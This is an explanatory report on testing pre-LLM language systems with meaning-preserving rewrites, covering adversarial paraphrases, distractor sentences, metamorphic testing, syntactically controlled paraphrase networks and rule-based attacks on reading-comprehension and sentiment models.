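# Testing language systems with meaning-preserving rewrites before large language models

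## Testing language systems with rewrites that keep the meaning

Testing with meaning-preserving rewrites is a method from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. The tester takes an input that a system already handles, rewords it so that a competent reader would still expect the same output, and checks whether the output changes. From about 2017 to 2021, researchers applied the method to text classifiers, paraphrase detectors and question-answering models, and found that changes as small as a contraction could make a correct output wrong.

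Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) give an example in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*. According to a passage in their example, several notorious court cases led to "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". When asked "What has been the result of this publicity?", a question-answering model correctly returned that phrase. When the question began with "What's been" instead, the model returned "teacher misconduct", which would mean that the publicity led to the misconduct.

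### What counts as a failure

Write f for the model, x for the original input and x′ for the rewrite. Ribeiro and colleagues define SemEq(x, x′) as 1 if the two inputs have the same meaning and 0 otherwise. The rewrite x′ exposes a failure of f when

SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and f(x) ≠ f(x′).

A flip is a change in a model's prediction after its input is rewritten without changing the meaning. A model that never flips is invariant to these rewrites. A rewrite that flips the prediction to a wrong answer is a kind of adversarial example, an input altered so that a model errs even though the correct answer is unchanged or known.

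Checking the condition does not require knowing the correct answer. If a question has only one right answer, a flip proves that the model was wrong at least once, even when nobody knows which time. The inference is weaker when answers are free phrases, since "1880" and "in 1880" differ without either being wrong. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues started only from inputs that the model had answered correctly, so all the flips they count go from right to wrong.

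Whether two sentences have the "same meaning" depends on the task. "Ray Charles is legendary" and "Ray Charles was legendary" differ in tense, which might matter to a biographer. A program that only has to tell praise from complaint should treat them alike, yet the sentiment model in the study switched from positive to negative. Here, a meaning-preserving rewrite is a changed input that a competent reader would expect to produce the same output on the task. Typing errors are different. Changing "has" to "haL" in the publicity question also produced the wrong answer, but the question no longer made sense. People write "What's" every day, so Ribeiro and colleagues regard failures on such rewrites as ordinary bugs that users will meet even if no one is attacking the system. They then searched for general replacement rules that flip many predictions at once.

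Researchers usually measure a model by its held-out accuracy, which is how often it is right on data set aside from training. This can completely miss failures caused by wording, because test data is usually gathered in the same way as training data and shares its patterns of phrasing. For example, the training questions for the visual question-answering system in the 2018 study all began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How". For one picture, the system answered "Wood" to "What kind of floor is it?" and "Marble" to "Which kind of floor is it?". A test set with the same six openings would not reveal this fault, because it contains no "Which" questions. Spelling "color" as "colour" also changed answers, and the researchers suspected an American bias in the data collection.

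### The tasks and the models

Most of the studies concern five tasks. In sentiment classification, the model labels a text as favorable or unfavorable. For example, "Yeah, the movie pretty much sucked" should be labeled unfavorable. In textual entailment, the model labels whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" implies "A man is playing an instrument", contradicts "The stage is empty" and leaves open "The man is famous". In paraphrase identification, the model labels whether two sentences mean the same thing. The best-known data set for this task, Quora Question Pairs, contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, each labeled as duplicates or not. "How can an adult learn to swim?" and "What is the best way for a grown-up to learn swimming?" would be labeled duplicates.

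Researchers mostly tested reading comprehension on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which holds 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer is always a stretch of words in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph says that Nikola Tesla's uncles raised the money for him to leave Gospić for Prague in 1880. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the answer is "Prague". Researchers score SQuAD by F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Visual question answering uses a picture instead of a paragraph. For one photograph, the question is "What color is the tray?" and the answer is "Pink".

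Researchers ran these tests on two generations of models. The earlier models, LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, read a text one word at a time and carry forward a numerical summary, using learned gates to control how much of the summary to keep at each step. Researchers typically trained an LSTM only on examples of one task, though they often started from ready-made numerical representations of single words. BERT, which Google released in late 2018, processes all the words of a passage together, so its representation of each word depends on the words on both sides. Google first pretrained BERT on a large body of text, mainly by having it fill in missing words. Other researchers then fine-tuned it by adding a small output layer and continuing the training on labeled examples of one task. From late 2018 to about 2021, BERT and close relatives such as RoBERTa were the standard models,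 and this report calls those years the BERT era.

### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

The flips described so far are cases of over-sensitivity, in which the output changes although the meaning has not. A model can also show over-stability, which means that it keeps its output when the meaning has changed in a way that matters. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, drew the distinction by comparison with image recognition. Vision models are over-sensitive because noise too faint for the eye can change the label they give a photograph. Few small changes to a text are as harmless. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" look similar but report different events, and the reading models of the day tended to treat such sentences as interchangeable.

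Jia and Liang decided against testing with paraphrases because "most edits to a sentence do actually change its meaning," which made reliable paraphrases too hard to generate. Instead, they left the question unchanged and added a distracting sentence to the end of the passage. In one passage, John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question was which quarterback was 38 in that game. A strong model answered "John Elway" but switched to "Jeff Dean" after the researchers appended "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."

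The model is over-stable because it still matches a sentence to the question after changes that should rule the sentence out. A sentence about a quarterback aged 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII would answer the question. Once the age, the game and the numeral are changed, the sentence no longer answers it, but the model still accepts it. This can look like over-sensitivity because the output changed and the right answer did not.

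Their main procedure, ADDSENT, builds the distractor in four steps:

1. Change the question so that it asks something else. Nouns and adjectives give way to antonyms, and names and numbers to near neighbors in a space of word vectors. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Pick a fake answer of the same grammatical or semantic type as the true one, from a fixed list. Here it is "Central Park".
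3. Combine the two into a statement by means of about 50 hand-written rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowdworkers correct the grammar and three more throw out any sentence that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer.

The procedure then tries each remaining sentence on the model and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. Across sixteen published models and 1,000 SQuAD questions, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. A variant called ADDANY, which searches for ten words, grammatical or not, that mislead the model, lowered the average F1 score of four models to 6.7.

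Part of the ADDSENT drop comes from picking the worst of up to five added sentences. People also lost 13.1 points under that rule, from 92.6 to 79.5, much of it because picking the worst result catches ordinary careless mistakes. Adding one approved sentence at random gives a fairer comparison. People then lost 3.4 points, while the sixteen models still averaged only about 47. When a model that had been right went wrong under ADDSENT, its new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also checked 100 failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could pass for a real answer to the question.

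The models relied largely on lexical overlap, the extent to which two texts share the same words. Of the questions that one strong model still answered correctly under ADDSENT, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. Correct answers to short questions also survived more often, since changing one word of a short question leaves few words for the distractor to share with it. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) supports this reading with a later and better SQuAD model. It scored how much each question word contributed to the prediction on 100 ADDSENT examples, and found that a distractor failed to mislead the model when it lacked a high-scoring content word from the question.

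Training on distractors gave only narrow protection. Jia and Liang retrained one model on passages with raw ADDSENT sentences, and its score under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor to the start of the passage and used a new list of fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the fake answers used in training.

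Over-stability improves a model's score on invariance tests. A model that returns the same output c for every input passes every such test, because f(x) = c = f(x′) for any pair and the condition f(x) ≠ f(x′) never holds. Restricting the test to inputs that the model got right does not help. A classifier that labels every review positive is right on half of a balanced set, and no rewording will change its output on that half. Less extreme models benefit too. A sentiment classifier that ignores the word "not" will give the same output under many rewordings, including some that should change it. A low flip rate is therefore evidence of competence only alongside a good accuracy score, and preferably alongside a test in which the correct output does change.

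Jia and Liang's own measure avoids the problem because it counts correct answers where an invariance test counts changes. For a passage p, a question q and a true answer a, let A be the procedure that alters the example and v the F1 score of the model's answer. The adversarial accuracy is the average over a test set D:

Adv(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f).

A model with one fixed answer scores close to zero here, as it does on the unaltered questions.

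### Two older versions of the test

Reworded questions and the problem of constant outputs both appeared well before neural networks came to dominate the field. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a question-answering competition as part of TREC-9, the ninth Text REtrieval Conference. Systems had to find short snippets containing the answer in about three gigabytes of news text. The questions came from the logs of the Encarta encyclopedia and the Excite search engine. According to NIST's *TREC-9 QA Data* (2002), assessors added variants that were meant to be semantically identical to an existing question but syntactically different. They wrote 193 variants of 54 questions, between one and seven for each. NIST says they did so without seeing the answers and aimed for natural phrasing as well as equivalence. "Who was Jane Goodall?" had four variants, including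 "What is Jane Goodall known for?" and "What made Jane Goodall famous?" Strictly, these are not quite the same question, because her nationality would partly answer the first but none of the others.

Some systems gave stable results across the variants because they reduced differently worded questions to a common internal form or stored their replies to similar questions. Others gave inconsistent results, and NIST explained why. A program that recognized "How tall is X?" as a request for a height could miss "X is how tall?". Searches for "Where is your corpus callosum?" and "What part of your body contains the corpus callosum?" returned different documents.

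In *Question Answering*, Diekema, Liu and colleagues (2000) at Syracuse University examined their system's results on 54 sets of reworded questions. In one run, wording made no difference for 25 sets, mostly because the system found no correct answer to any version. In the 29 sets where wording did matter, the most common cause was a search term that appeared in one version but not another. This accounted for all of the difference in 12 sets and part of it in 7 more. Wrong or missing guesses about the kind of answer wanted also contributed. In seven sets, some of the variation came from graders who had accepted an answer to one version and rejected the same answer to another, so measured flips can include grading errors.

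Software engineers arrived at a more general form of the test while working on a different problem. Testers normally compare a program's output with the correct output, and a means of telling whether an output is correct is called a test oracle. Many programs have no practical oracle. For example, nobody can easily confirm that a route through a large network is the shortest. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking how outputs relate to each other instead. If the network's connections run both ways, the shortest route from a to b must be as long as the shortest route from b to a. A program that returns different lengths for the two has a bug, and the tester can detect it without knowing the true length.

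Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, define a metamorphic relation as a relation among several inputs of a program and their outputs. The standard example is sin(x) = sin(π − x), which lets a tester check a sine program without a table of sines. Segura and colleagues trace simpler checks, limited to identities, to earlier work on numerical programs and fault tolerance. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic Relation Generation*, judge that metamorphic testing has become one of the mainstream ways to test programs without an oracle, a means of telling whether an output is correct.

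Testing a language model with a paraphrase fits this scheme. The relation between the inputs is SemEq(x, x′) = 1, the relation between the outputs is equality, and nobody needs to know the right answer. CheckList, a 2020 set of behavioral tests for language models, uses the same relation in its invariance tests. Metamorphic relations can also require something other than equality. Chen and colleagues test a solver of linear equations by swapping two columns of the matrix, which must swap the two matching entries of the solution. Segura and colleagues check that adding a keyword to a search engine query never increases the number of results. Relations that require a particular change can catch a program that always returns the same output, which would satisfy every relation that requires equality. A solver that always returned (1, 2) would fail the column swap, because the second output would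 have to be (2, 1), although one that always returned (0, 0) would still pass.

The analogy is weaker for language because no theorem guarantees that two English sentences mean the same thing. The identity sin(x) = sin(π − x) is a theorem, so a violation beyond rounding error shows that the program is wrong. When a language model's output changes between x and x′, the change shows an error only if the person or program that set SemEq(x, x′) = 1 was correct.

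## Generating paraphrases with a chosen sentence structure

Swapping "What is" for "What's" doesn't change a sentence's structure. A harder test rearranges the sentence, for example by moving a clause to the front. Jia and Liang had avoided paraphrases because they found reliable ones too hard to generate. A year later, in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to write paraphrases. Their syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN) takes a sentence and a target structure and writes a paraphrase in that structure.

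### Fifty million pairs from Czech

Training such a network takes a very large number of sentence pairs with the same meaning, and no public collection was big enough. Back-translation, which paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back, supplied them. Where a human translation already exists, only the second step is needed. In *ParaNMT-50M*, Wieting and Gimpel (2017) started from CzEng, a corpus of more than 51 million sentences in both Czech and English, much of it film subtitles. They translated the Czech side into English with a neural system and paired each result with the original English sentence. One pair matches "it was good in spite of the taste" with "despite the flavor, it felt good". The method came from *Learning Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings from Back-Translated Bitext* (2017), and scaling it up took over 10,000 hours of GPU time.

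Earlier tests had found little difference between Czech, German and French as the source language, but much larger differences between kinds of text. CzEng has short sentences, which machines translate better, and more varied structures than the three other corpora that Wieting and Gimpel compared. Parliamentary proceedings, for instance, were repetitive.

The pairs are noisy. Two experts graded 500 of them, 100 from each of five bands of an automatic similarity score. In the top band, 86 were strong paraphrases, and in the bottom band, 92 were not equivalent at all. Wieting and Gimpel estimate that the corpus holds about 30 million strong paraphrases. The other 20 million or so pairs are looser.

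### Labeling the structures

Iyyer and colleagues also needed to know the structure of each sentence. Labeling millions of pairs by hand was out of the question, so they ran an automatic parser over the corpus. A constituency parse divides a sentence into nested phrases. With the words removed, the parse of "She drove home." is

(S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.))

The sentence (S) consists of a noun phrase (NP) containing a pronoun, a verb phrase (VP) containing a past-tense verb and another noun phrase, and a full stop. A template keeps only the top two levels of this structure, here (S(NP)(VP)(.)). Thousands of sentences that differ in their details share this template.

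Each pair consists of two sentences, s₁ and s₂, with parses p₁ and p₂. During training, the network receives s₁ and p₂ and learns to output s₂. Iyyer and colleagues also included every pair in reverse, because machine-translated English has distinctive patterns that the network would otherwise learn to reproduce. Because the corpus was large, they chose a parser that was fast but less accurate than the best available, and its mistakes appear in some of the failures described below.

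### How the network uses the target structure

SCPN has an encoder and a decoder, both built from LSTMs. The encoder reads s₁ in both directions and produces a vector for each word (strictly, for each word or piece of a word). The decoder then writes the paraphrase one word at a time. At step t it updates its internal state as follows:

h_t = LSTM([w_{t−1}; a_t; z_t])

The semicolons mean that the three vectors are joined end to end.

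- w_{t−1} represents the previous word of the output. In training this is the previous word of the true s₂, and in use it is the word that the decoder has just written.
- a_t is a weighted average of the encoder's vectors for the source sentence. The network computes new weights at every step, so it can draw mainly on "burglar" when it is about to write "thief".
- z_t is a weighted average of vectors for the target parse.

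The first two inputs were standard in paraphrasing networks of the time, and the third gives the user control over sentence structure. A separate LSTM reads the target parse symbol by symbol and produces vectors q₁, q₂ and so on. A written-out parse can run to hundreds of symbols, too many to fit into one fixed vector, so the network computes a new weighted sum z_t = Σ β_{t,j} q_j at each step. The weight β_{t,j} depends on the score h_{t−1}ᵀ W q_j, where W is a learned matrix, so the part of the tree that matters for the next word gets the most weight. The decoder can also copy words from the source, which helps with names.

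This design requires a full parse of the intended paraphrase, which few users would want to write. When given only a template, the network lost the meaning of the source and often produced short, formulaic sentences, apparently because it relied on the full parse to set the length and the order of clauses. Iyyer and colleagues therefore trained a second network with the same architecture, the parse generator. It takes the source parse p₁ and a target template t₂ and produces a complete parse for the paraphrase network.

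The researchers used the twenty most frequent templates in ParaNMT-50M as targets. Because many templates do not suit a given sentence, the researchers discarded any output whose n-gram overlap with the source was below 0.5 or whose similarity score was below 0.7. N-gram overlap measures how many short word sequences the two sentences share. The similarity score compares two sentence vectors, which Wieting and Gimpel had built from averages over words and three-letter sequences.

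The similarity filter has two weaknesses. Wieting and Gimpel trained its word vectors on ParaNMT-50M, the same noisy paraphrase pairs used to train SCPN, so the filter is not an independent check. Averaging the word vectors also ignores word order, so a rewrite that swaps who did what to whom could score well.

### One sentence through the pipeline

Take "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes", one of the researchers' own examples.

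1. The parser turns the sentence into p₁, a noun phrase ("you") followed by a long verb phrase.
2. The user picks the template (S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)), which stands for a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase.
3. The parse generator combines p₁ with the template and writes a complete tree, with a place for each word.
4. The paraphrase network reads the source sentence and the new tree and writes "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief."
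5. The filters compare the result with the source. Here the two share the run "when the time comes".

The clause has moved to the front as requested, but "burglar" has also become "thief", and "seem to be" has become the more certain "will be". That last change should not affect a sentiment classifier's output, but it would matter to a reader who wanted to know how sure the speaker was.

### Checking the paraphrases

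Iyyer and colleagues compared SCPN with plain back-translation, which used one system to translate from English to Czech and back. Three crowdworkers rated each of 100 pairs per system, all of which had passed the filters and changed their template. The figures are percentages of ratings.

| System | Grammatical paraphrase | Ungrammatical paraphrase | Not a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN with the full target parse | 63.7 | 14.0 | 22.3 |
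| SCPN with a template | 62.3 | 19.3 | 18.3 |
| Back-translation | 65.0 | 17.3 | 17.7 |

The three systems scored about the same, so controlling sentence structure reduced quality only a little. But the quality was modest, since raters rejected the output as a paraphrase nearly one time in five, even after filtering.

To test how well SCPN controls sentence structure, Iyyer and colleagues counted how often its output had exactly the same template as the target sentence. It matched 64.5% of the time when given the target sentence's real parse (the gold parse) and 51.6% of the time when given a parse from the parse generator. At the top of the tree, 99.9% of the generated parses had the right template. Lower down, they can differ from the real parse in the order or presence of smaller phrases, and the researchers suspect that this makes the decoder less accurate. Exact matching is also strict,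 because one extra phrase counts as a miss. Back-translation, which isn't given a target structure, matched 11.1% of the time.

Without a specified target structure, paraphrasing systems tend to keep the structure of the source and change a few words. Back-translation returned a sentence with the source's template in 28.7% of cases. SCPN retrained without z_t did so in 38.6% of cases, and its outputs often differed from the source only by a few substituted words. The training pairs help explain this. Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, found that the source and target share a template in 33.6% of ParaNMT-50M test pairs. A network that learns from such pairs without seeing the target structure cannot tell which rearrangement it should produce, so keeping the source order is a safe guess.

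### The attack on two classifiers

The researchers then used SCPN against two classifiers, both bidirectional LSTMs. One labeled film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative, with 83.1% accuracy. The other judged textual entailment on SICK, a set of short, simple sentence pairs, with 82.1% accuracy. For SICK, they rewrote only the first sentence of each pair.

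SCPN produced up to ten rewrites per sentence, using ten templates drawn at random from the list of twenty. Back-translation contributed its ten most probable outputs. Iyyer and colleagues counted an example as broken if the classifier classified the original correctly but got at least one rewrite wrong.

SCPN broke 41.8% of the SST examples and 33.8% of the SICK examples, compared with 20.2% and 20.4% for back-translation. Crowdworkers who checked samples of the successful rewrites chose the original label for only about 77% of those from SCPN on both datasets, so the raw figures overstate how often meaning-preserving rewrites fooled the classifiers. On SST, for example, the classifier correctly labeled "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" but mislabeled SCPN's rewrite, "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure."

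Control over sentence structure probably accounts for much of the gap. The ten most probable translations of a sentence often differ by only a word or two, so they count as far fewer than ten separate attempts, whereas each of ten templates requires a different structure. Still, back-translation broke a fifth of the examples in each set, mostly by swapping words, such as "much more enjoyable" for "far more pleasurable". Iyyer and colleagues called it "alarming" that such a simple change had so large an effect.

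Adding SCPN's paraphrases to the training data made both classifiers harder to break. The attack also worked on a strong sentiment classifier, which had 91.9% accuracy on SST-2, the two-label version of the treebank. When Huang and Chang used SCPN to generate five rewrites of each sentence, 46.7% of the classifier's predictions changed.

### Where the rewrites go wrong

Most failures begin with a template that does not fit the sentence. For the burglar sentence, one template calls for a string of noun phrases, and SCPN produced "look at the time the thief comes." Iyyer and colleagues mark this output as a failure, but not "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?", which replaces a remark about the listener with a question about finding a burglar. Turning a statement into a question nearly always changes what the sentence does, so some of the twenty templates are poorly suited to tests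 that require the meaning to stay the same.

A template can also be too coarse to preserve all of the source's meaning. One source sentence says that Damian encouraged the speaker, criticized, and always made him go deeper. Given the template, SCPN wrote "but damian supported me, he always made me go a little deeper", which omits the criticism. Given the full gold parse, it produced three clauses, but the middle one became "he told me".

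Parser errors cause other losses. In a sentence from a passage that reads like a novel, a man named Grishanov thinks that Zacharias did not deserve to die. The parser misread the sentence, the mistake carried over into the template, and the paraphrase left out Grishanov and stated his opinion as fact.

Some of the successful attacks have the same defect. A review that begins "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style" became "so he's filmed in a natural, unforced style", without the opening praise, and the classifier then got the label wrong. A human reader would probably still call the rewrite positive, but it is weaker evidence of a bug than the sentence about the suffering child, because it leaves out some of the information that the label depended on.

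### Later generators

Researchers addressed these faults one at a time. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Neural Syntactic Preordering for Controlled Paraphrase Generation*, measured how poorly a fixed list of templates fits individual sentences. When they gave SCPN ten templates per sentence, a similarity filter rejected 40.6% of the outputs. Their own system works out, in two stages, which rearrangements are plausible for each sentence, rather than using a fixed list.

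The first network replaces two phrases of the sentence with labels. "If it continues to rain I will carry an umbrella" becomes "If S I will VP", which the network rewrites as "I will VP if S". It repeats this inside the replaced phrases to get a new order for all the words. The second network writes the paraphrase from the source sentence, guided by numbers that mark this order. The filter rejected 15.9% of the results, close to the 12.7% for a paraphraser without structural control.

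Crowdworkers in Goyal and Durrett's study rejected 39.3% of SCPN's filtered outputs as paraphrases, compared with 32.9% for the new system. Both figures are well above the 18.3% that Iyyer and colleagues had reported for SCPN, possibly because Goyal and Durrett removed sentences shorter than eight words from their data. The new system's reordering did not always preserve meaning either. SCPN turned "i was the first grower to use hydroponics" into "where did i have the first tendency to use hydroponics?" The new system produced "i used hydroponics for the first time", which is more fluent but still changes the meaning.

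*Controllable Paraphrase Generation with a Syntactic Exemplar* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2019) also does away with the template. The user instead supplies an example sentence, and the system imitates its structure. To rewrite "his teammates' eyes got an ugly, hostile expression", the user might supply "the smell of flowers was thick and sweet". The ideal output is "the eyes of his teammates had turned ugly and hostile." The model encodes the meaning of one sentence and the syntax of the other separately. During training, the researchers randomly replaced words in the syntax input with others of the same part of speech to keep the model from memorizing them. After training, the model needs no parser.

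On their test set, SCPN with a full parse still did better than their system, scoring 19.2 against 13.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences with a human-written reference. But SCPN used a parser and had far more training data, and BLEU is a crude measure here, since returning the source sentence unchanged scored 18.5. Both systems tended to produce a sentence exactly as long as the example. When the example was too short, they left out part of the meaning. Asked to rewrite "don't you think that's a quite aggressive message?" with the structure of "that's worth something, ain't it?", SCPN produced "that's such news, don't you?"

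Kumar, Ahuja and colleagues (2020) tried to fix these abrupt endings in *Syntax-guided Controlled Generation of Paraphrases*. They also start from an example sentence, but they parse it and encode the tree directly, whereas SCPN flattens the tree into a string of symbols. The decoder learns when to move on to the next phrase of the tree, so a phrase can take as many words as the meaning requires. The user can also cut the tree at a chosen height. For "what are pure substances? what are some examples?", a shallow tree gave "what are pure substances?", a deeper one gave "what are some examples of pure substances?", and the full tree gave "a pure substance", because the system followed the example too closely. Three judges rated how well paraphrases of Quora questions kept the meaning, from 1 to 4. The best version of the new system averaged 2.99, Chen and colleagues' model 2.47 and SCPN 1.63.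 The SCPN score doesn't show how well the original performs, because Kumar and colleagues trained their SCPN on a data set at least fifty times smaller.

Huang and Chang trained a model, SynPG, without paraphrase pairs. It learns to reconstruct a sentence from its scrambled words and its parse. At test time, the user supplies a different parse. The scrambling is necessary because a model that sees the words in order can copy them and ignore the parse. Given full parses, SynPG matched the target template on 71.0% of ParaNMT-50M test pairs, against 83.9% for SCPN. With extra training text and fine-tuning on the target domain, it matched the template about as often as SCPN on two of the four data sets (86.3% against 87.1% on Quora questions, and 80.7% against 80.1% on MRPC), with slightly higher BLEU scores on both. Raters judged 44.3% of its outputs to be grammatical paraphrases, compared with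 63.6% for back-translation.

After 2020, researchers mostly built controlled paraphrasers by fine-tuning pretrained models. One of these, AESOP (2021), uses BART, a model that reads a text and writes a new one. *Syntactically Robust Training on Partially-Observed Data for Open Information Extraction* (2023) describes a simple remedy for unsuitable templates to go with it. The procedure counts how often each pair of parses, cut off near the top, occurs in ParaNMT-50M, and picks a target parse T_t for a source parse T_s with probability

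p(T_t | T_s) = #(T_s, T_t) / Σ_i #(T_s, T_i).

A structure is therefore never chosen if neither translators nor translation systems produced it from sentences like the source. Training on *ParaAMR* (2023), a data set that gives several differently structured paraphrases for each sentence, produced a better controlled generator than training on earlier collections. *PIP* (Wan, Huang and Chang, 2023) cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of ten.

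General-purpose language models did not at first make these specialized systems obsolete. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (2023), AESOP, with 140 million parameters, beat ChatGPT at controlled paraphrasing on every measure of meaning and structure, even when ChatGPT's prompt contained five worked examples. ChatGPT did better with an example sentence to imitate than with a parse. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, tested GPT-4 on a related task, writing any sentence that fits a given tree. It matched the tree exactly 17.55% of the time without examples and 19.54% with five. It often added words that the tree did not allow, such as the adjective in "There is clearly a big problem". Xefteri and colleagues got much closer with the far smaller GPT-2 large by generating several candidates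 in parallel and using a parser to favor the promising ones after each word. This raised its F1 score for matching the tree's phrases from 12.31 to about 93. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4 and the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

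## Searching for small replacement rules that change a model's answers

A paraphrase generator like SCPN finds rewrites that change a classifier's prediction one sentence at a time, and a developer still has to work out what those rewrites have in common. Ribeiro and colleagues automated that step. Their algorithm first looks for rewrites that each flip one prediction, called semantically equivalent adversaries (SEAs). It then condenses many of them into a few search-and-replace rules, called semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs), each of which flips many predictions. The algorithm needs only a model's outputs, so the researchers could run it on a reading-comprehension model, a visual question-answering model and a sentiment classifier.

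### Paraphrases with probabilities attached

The paraphrases come from back-translation, like SCPN's training data, but here the translation system also gives each paraphrase a probability. The technique comes from Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata (2017), in *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation*. Their system translates an English sentence E into French and keeps the K most probable translations, F₁ to F_K. It then translates all of them back into English at once, one word at a time. Each French sentence yields its own probabilities for the next English word, and the system averages these, giving more weight to the more probable translations:

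P(next word = w) = Σ_i P(F_i | E) · P(w | words so far, F_i)

With a second pivot language, the system averages the results for both languages. It calculates the probability of a paraphrase by multiplying the probabilities of all its words.

Using several translations matters because one French sentence seldom means exactly the same as the English one, and a single bad translation would spoil every paraphrase made from it. Mallinson and colleagues compared their probabilities with human ratings of paraphrased words and phrases. For every combination of languages, the probabilities matched the ratings more closely with several translations than with one. The best rank correlation was 0.53, so the probabilities are a useful but rough guide to meaning.

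Ribeiro and colleagues used Portuguese and French as pivot languages. They trained their translators on 2 million and 1 million sentence pairs, compared with the 39 million that Mallinson and colleagues had for French alone.

### Scoring whether the meaning is the same

The raw probabilities are not comparable between sentences. In their conference slides, Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with "good movie" and "good". A sentence counts among its own paraphrases, and here "good movie" comes back unchanged with probability 0.35, "good film" has 0.34 and "great movie" 0.1. For the single word "good", the word itself has 0.7 and "great" has 0.2. Replacing "good" with "great" therefore gets 0.1 in one case and 0.2 in the other, only because "good movie" has more close paraphrases to share the probability with. Dividing by the probability of the unchanged sentence removes the difference:

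S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

Both replacements now score 0.29, and "good film" scores 0.97. The cap at 1 covers paraphrases that are more probable than the original.

The algorithm sets SemEq(x, x′) = 1 when S(x, x′) is at least a threshold τ. The researchers asked crowdworkers whether candidate rewrites kept the meaning, and chose the τ that best separated the accepted rewrites from the rejected ones. This value, 0.0008, admits a rewrite 1,250 times less probable than the original. Such a low threshold makes some sense because a sentence's probability is a product of word probabilities, so three unlikely words at one in ten each already divide it by a thousand. Still, it lets through bad rewrites such as "movie good", which would score about 0.003 on the slide's figures.

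To find an adversary, the algorithm generates paraphrases and tries them on the model until the prediction changes or the score falls below τ. For the photograph of a pink tray, the model changed its answer to "Green" for each of these rewrites of "What color is the tray?", listed from the highest score to the lowest:

- "What colour is the tray?"
- "Which color is the tray?"
- "What color is it?"
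- "How color is tray?"

Ribeiro and colleagues count the first two as equivalent and the third as close enough to be useful. They reject the last because it is ungrammatical.

### From one rewrite to a rule

A rule r = (a → c) replaces the first occurrence of a in a sentence with c. The algorithm derives rules from each adversary in three steps, shown here for "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?".

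1. Find the smallest continuous change that turns one sentence into the other. This gives What → Which.
2. Add the neighboring word as context, which gives What color → Which color.
3. Replace words with part-of-speech tags, which mark a word's grammatical class. This gives What NOUN → Which NOUN, among others.

The first rule is too broad because it would turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". The second is safe but applies only to questions about color. The version with the tag covers "What floor", "What animal" and so on, without changing "What is he doing?".

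The algorithm then keeps a rule r only if SemEq(x, r(x)) = 1 for at least 90% of the sentences the rule changes. This removes rules that too often damage the meaning, such as What → Which. The 90% is measured with the translation score, and no person has judged the rules at this stage.

Many of the remaining rules overlap, and a developer will look at only a limited number of them, B. The algorithm therefore looks for the set R of at most B rules that maximizes

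Σ_x max_{r∈R} S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x)).

SEA(x, r(x)) is 1 if rule r keeps the meaning of x and flips the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Each example contributes the score of the best rewrite that breaks it, and counts only once even if several rules in the set break it. Suppose rule A flips the predictions for questions 1, 2 and 3, rule B flips those for questions 1 and 2, and rule C flips only the one for question 4, all with scores of 1. If the set can hold only two rules, A and B together cover three questions while A and C cover four, so C is the better second rule even though it flips fewer predictions than B.

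A total of this kind is submodular, meaning that a rule adds no more to a large set than to a smaller one contained in it. Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), but a greedy method that repeatedly adds the rule with the largest gain is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

The search can be slow. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues found in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* that the number of queries to the model grows with the square of the number of examples. Generating rules took them about a day with 1,000 examples and over two months with 9,999.

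### The rules for reading comprehension

Ribeiro and colleagues searched for rules that would make BiDAF, a reading model from before BERT, answer SQuAD questions incorrectly. The rule that caused the most errors made the smallest change, replacing "?" with "??". It turned 202 of the model's correct predictions, or 3%, into wrong ones. According to one passage, Cologne, the biggest city on the Rhine, has more than 1,050,000 people, and the river is about 1,230 km long. The model answered "How long is the Rhine?" with "1,230 km", but when the question ended in "??", it answered "more than 1,050,000".

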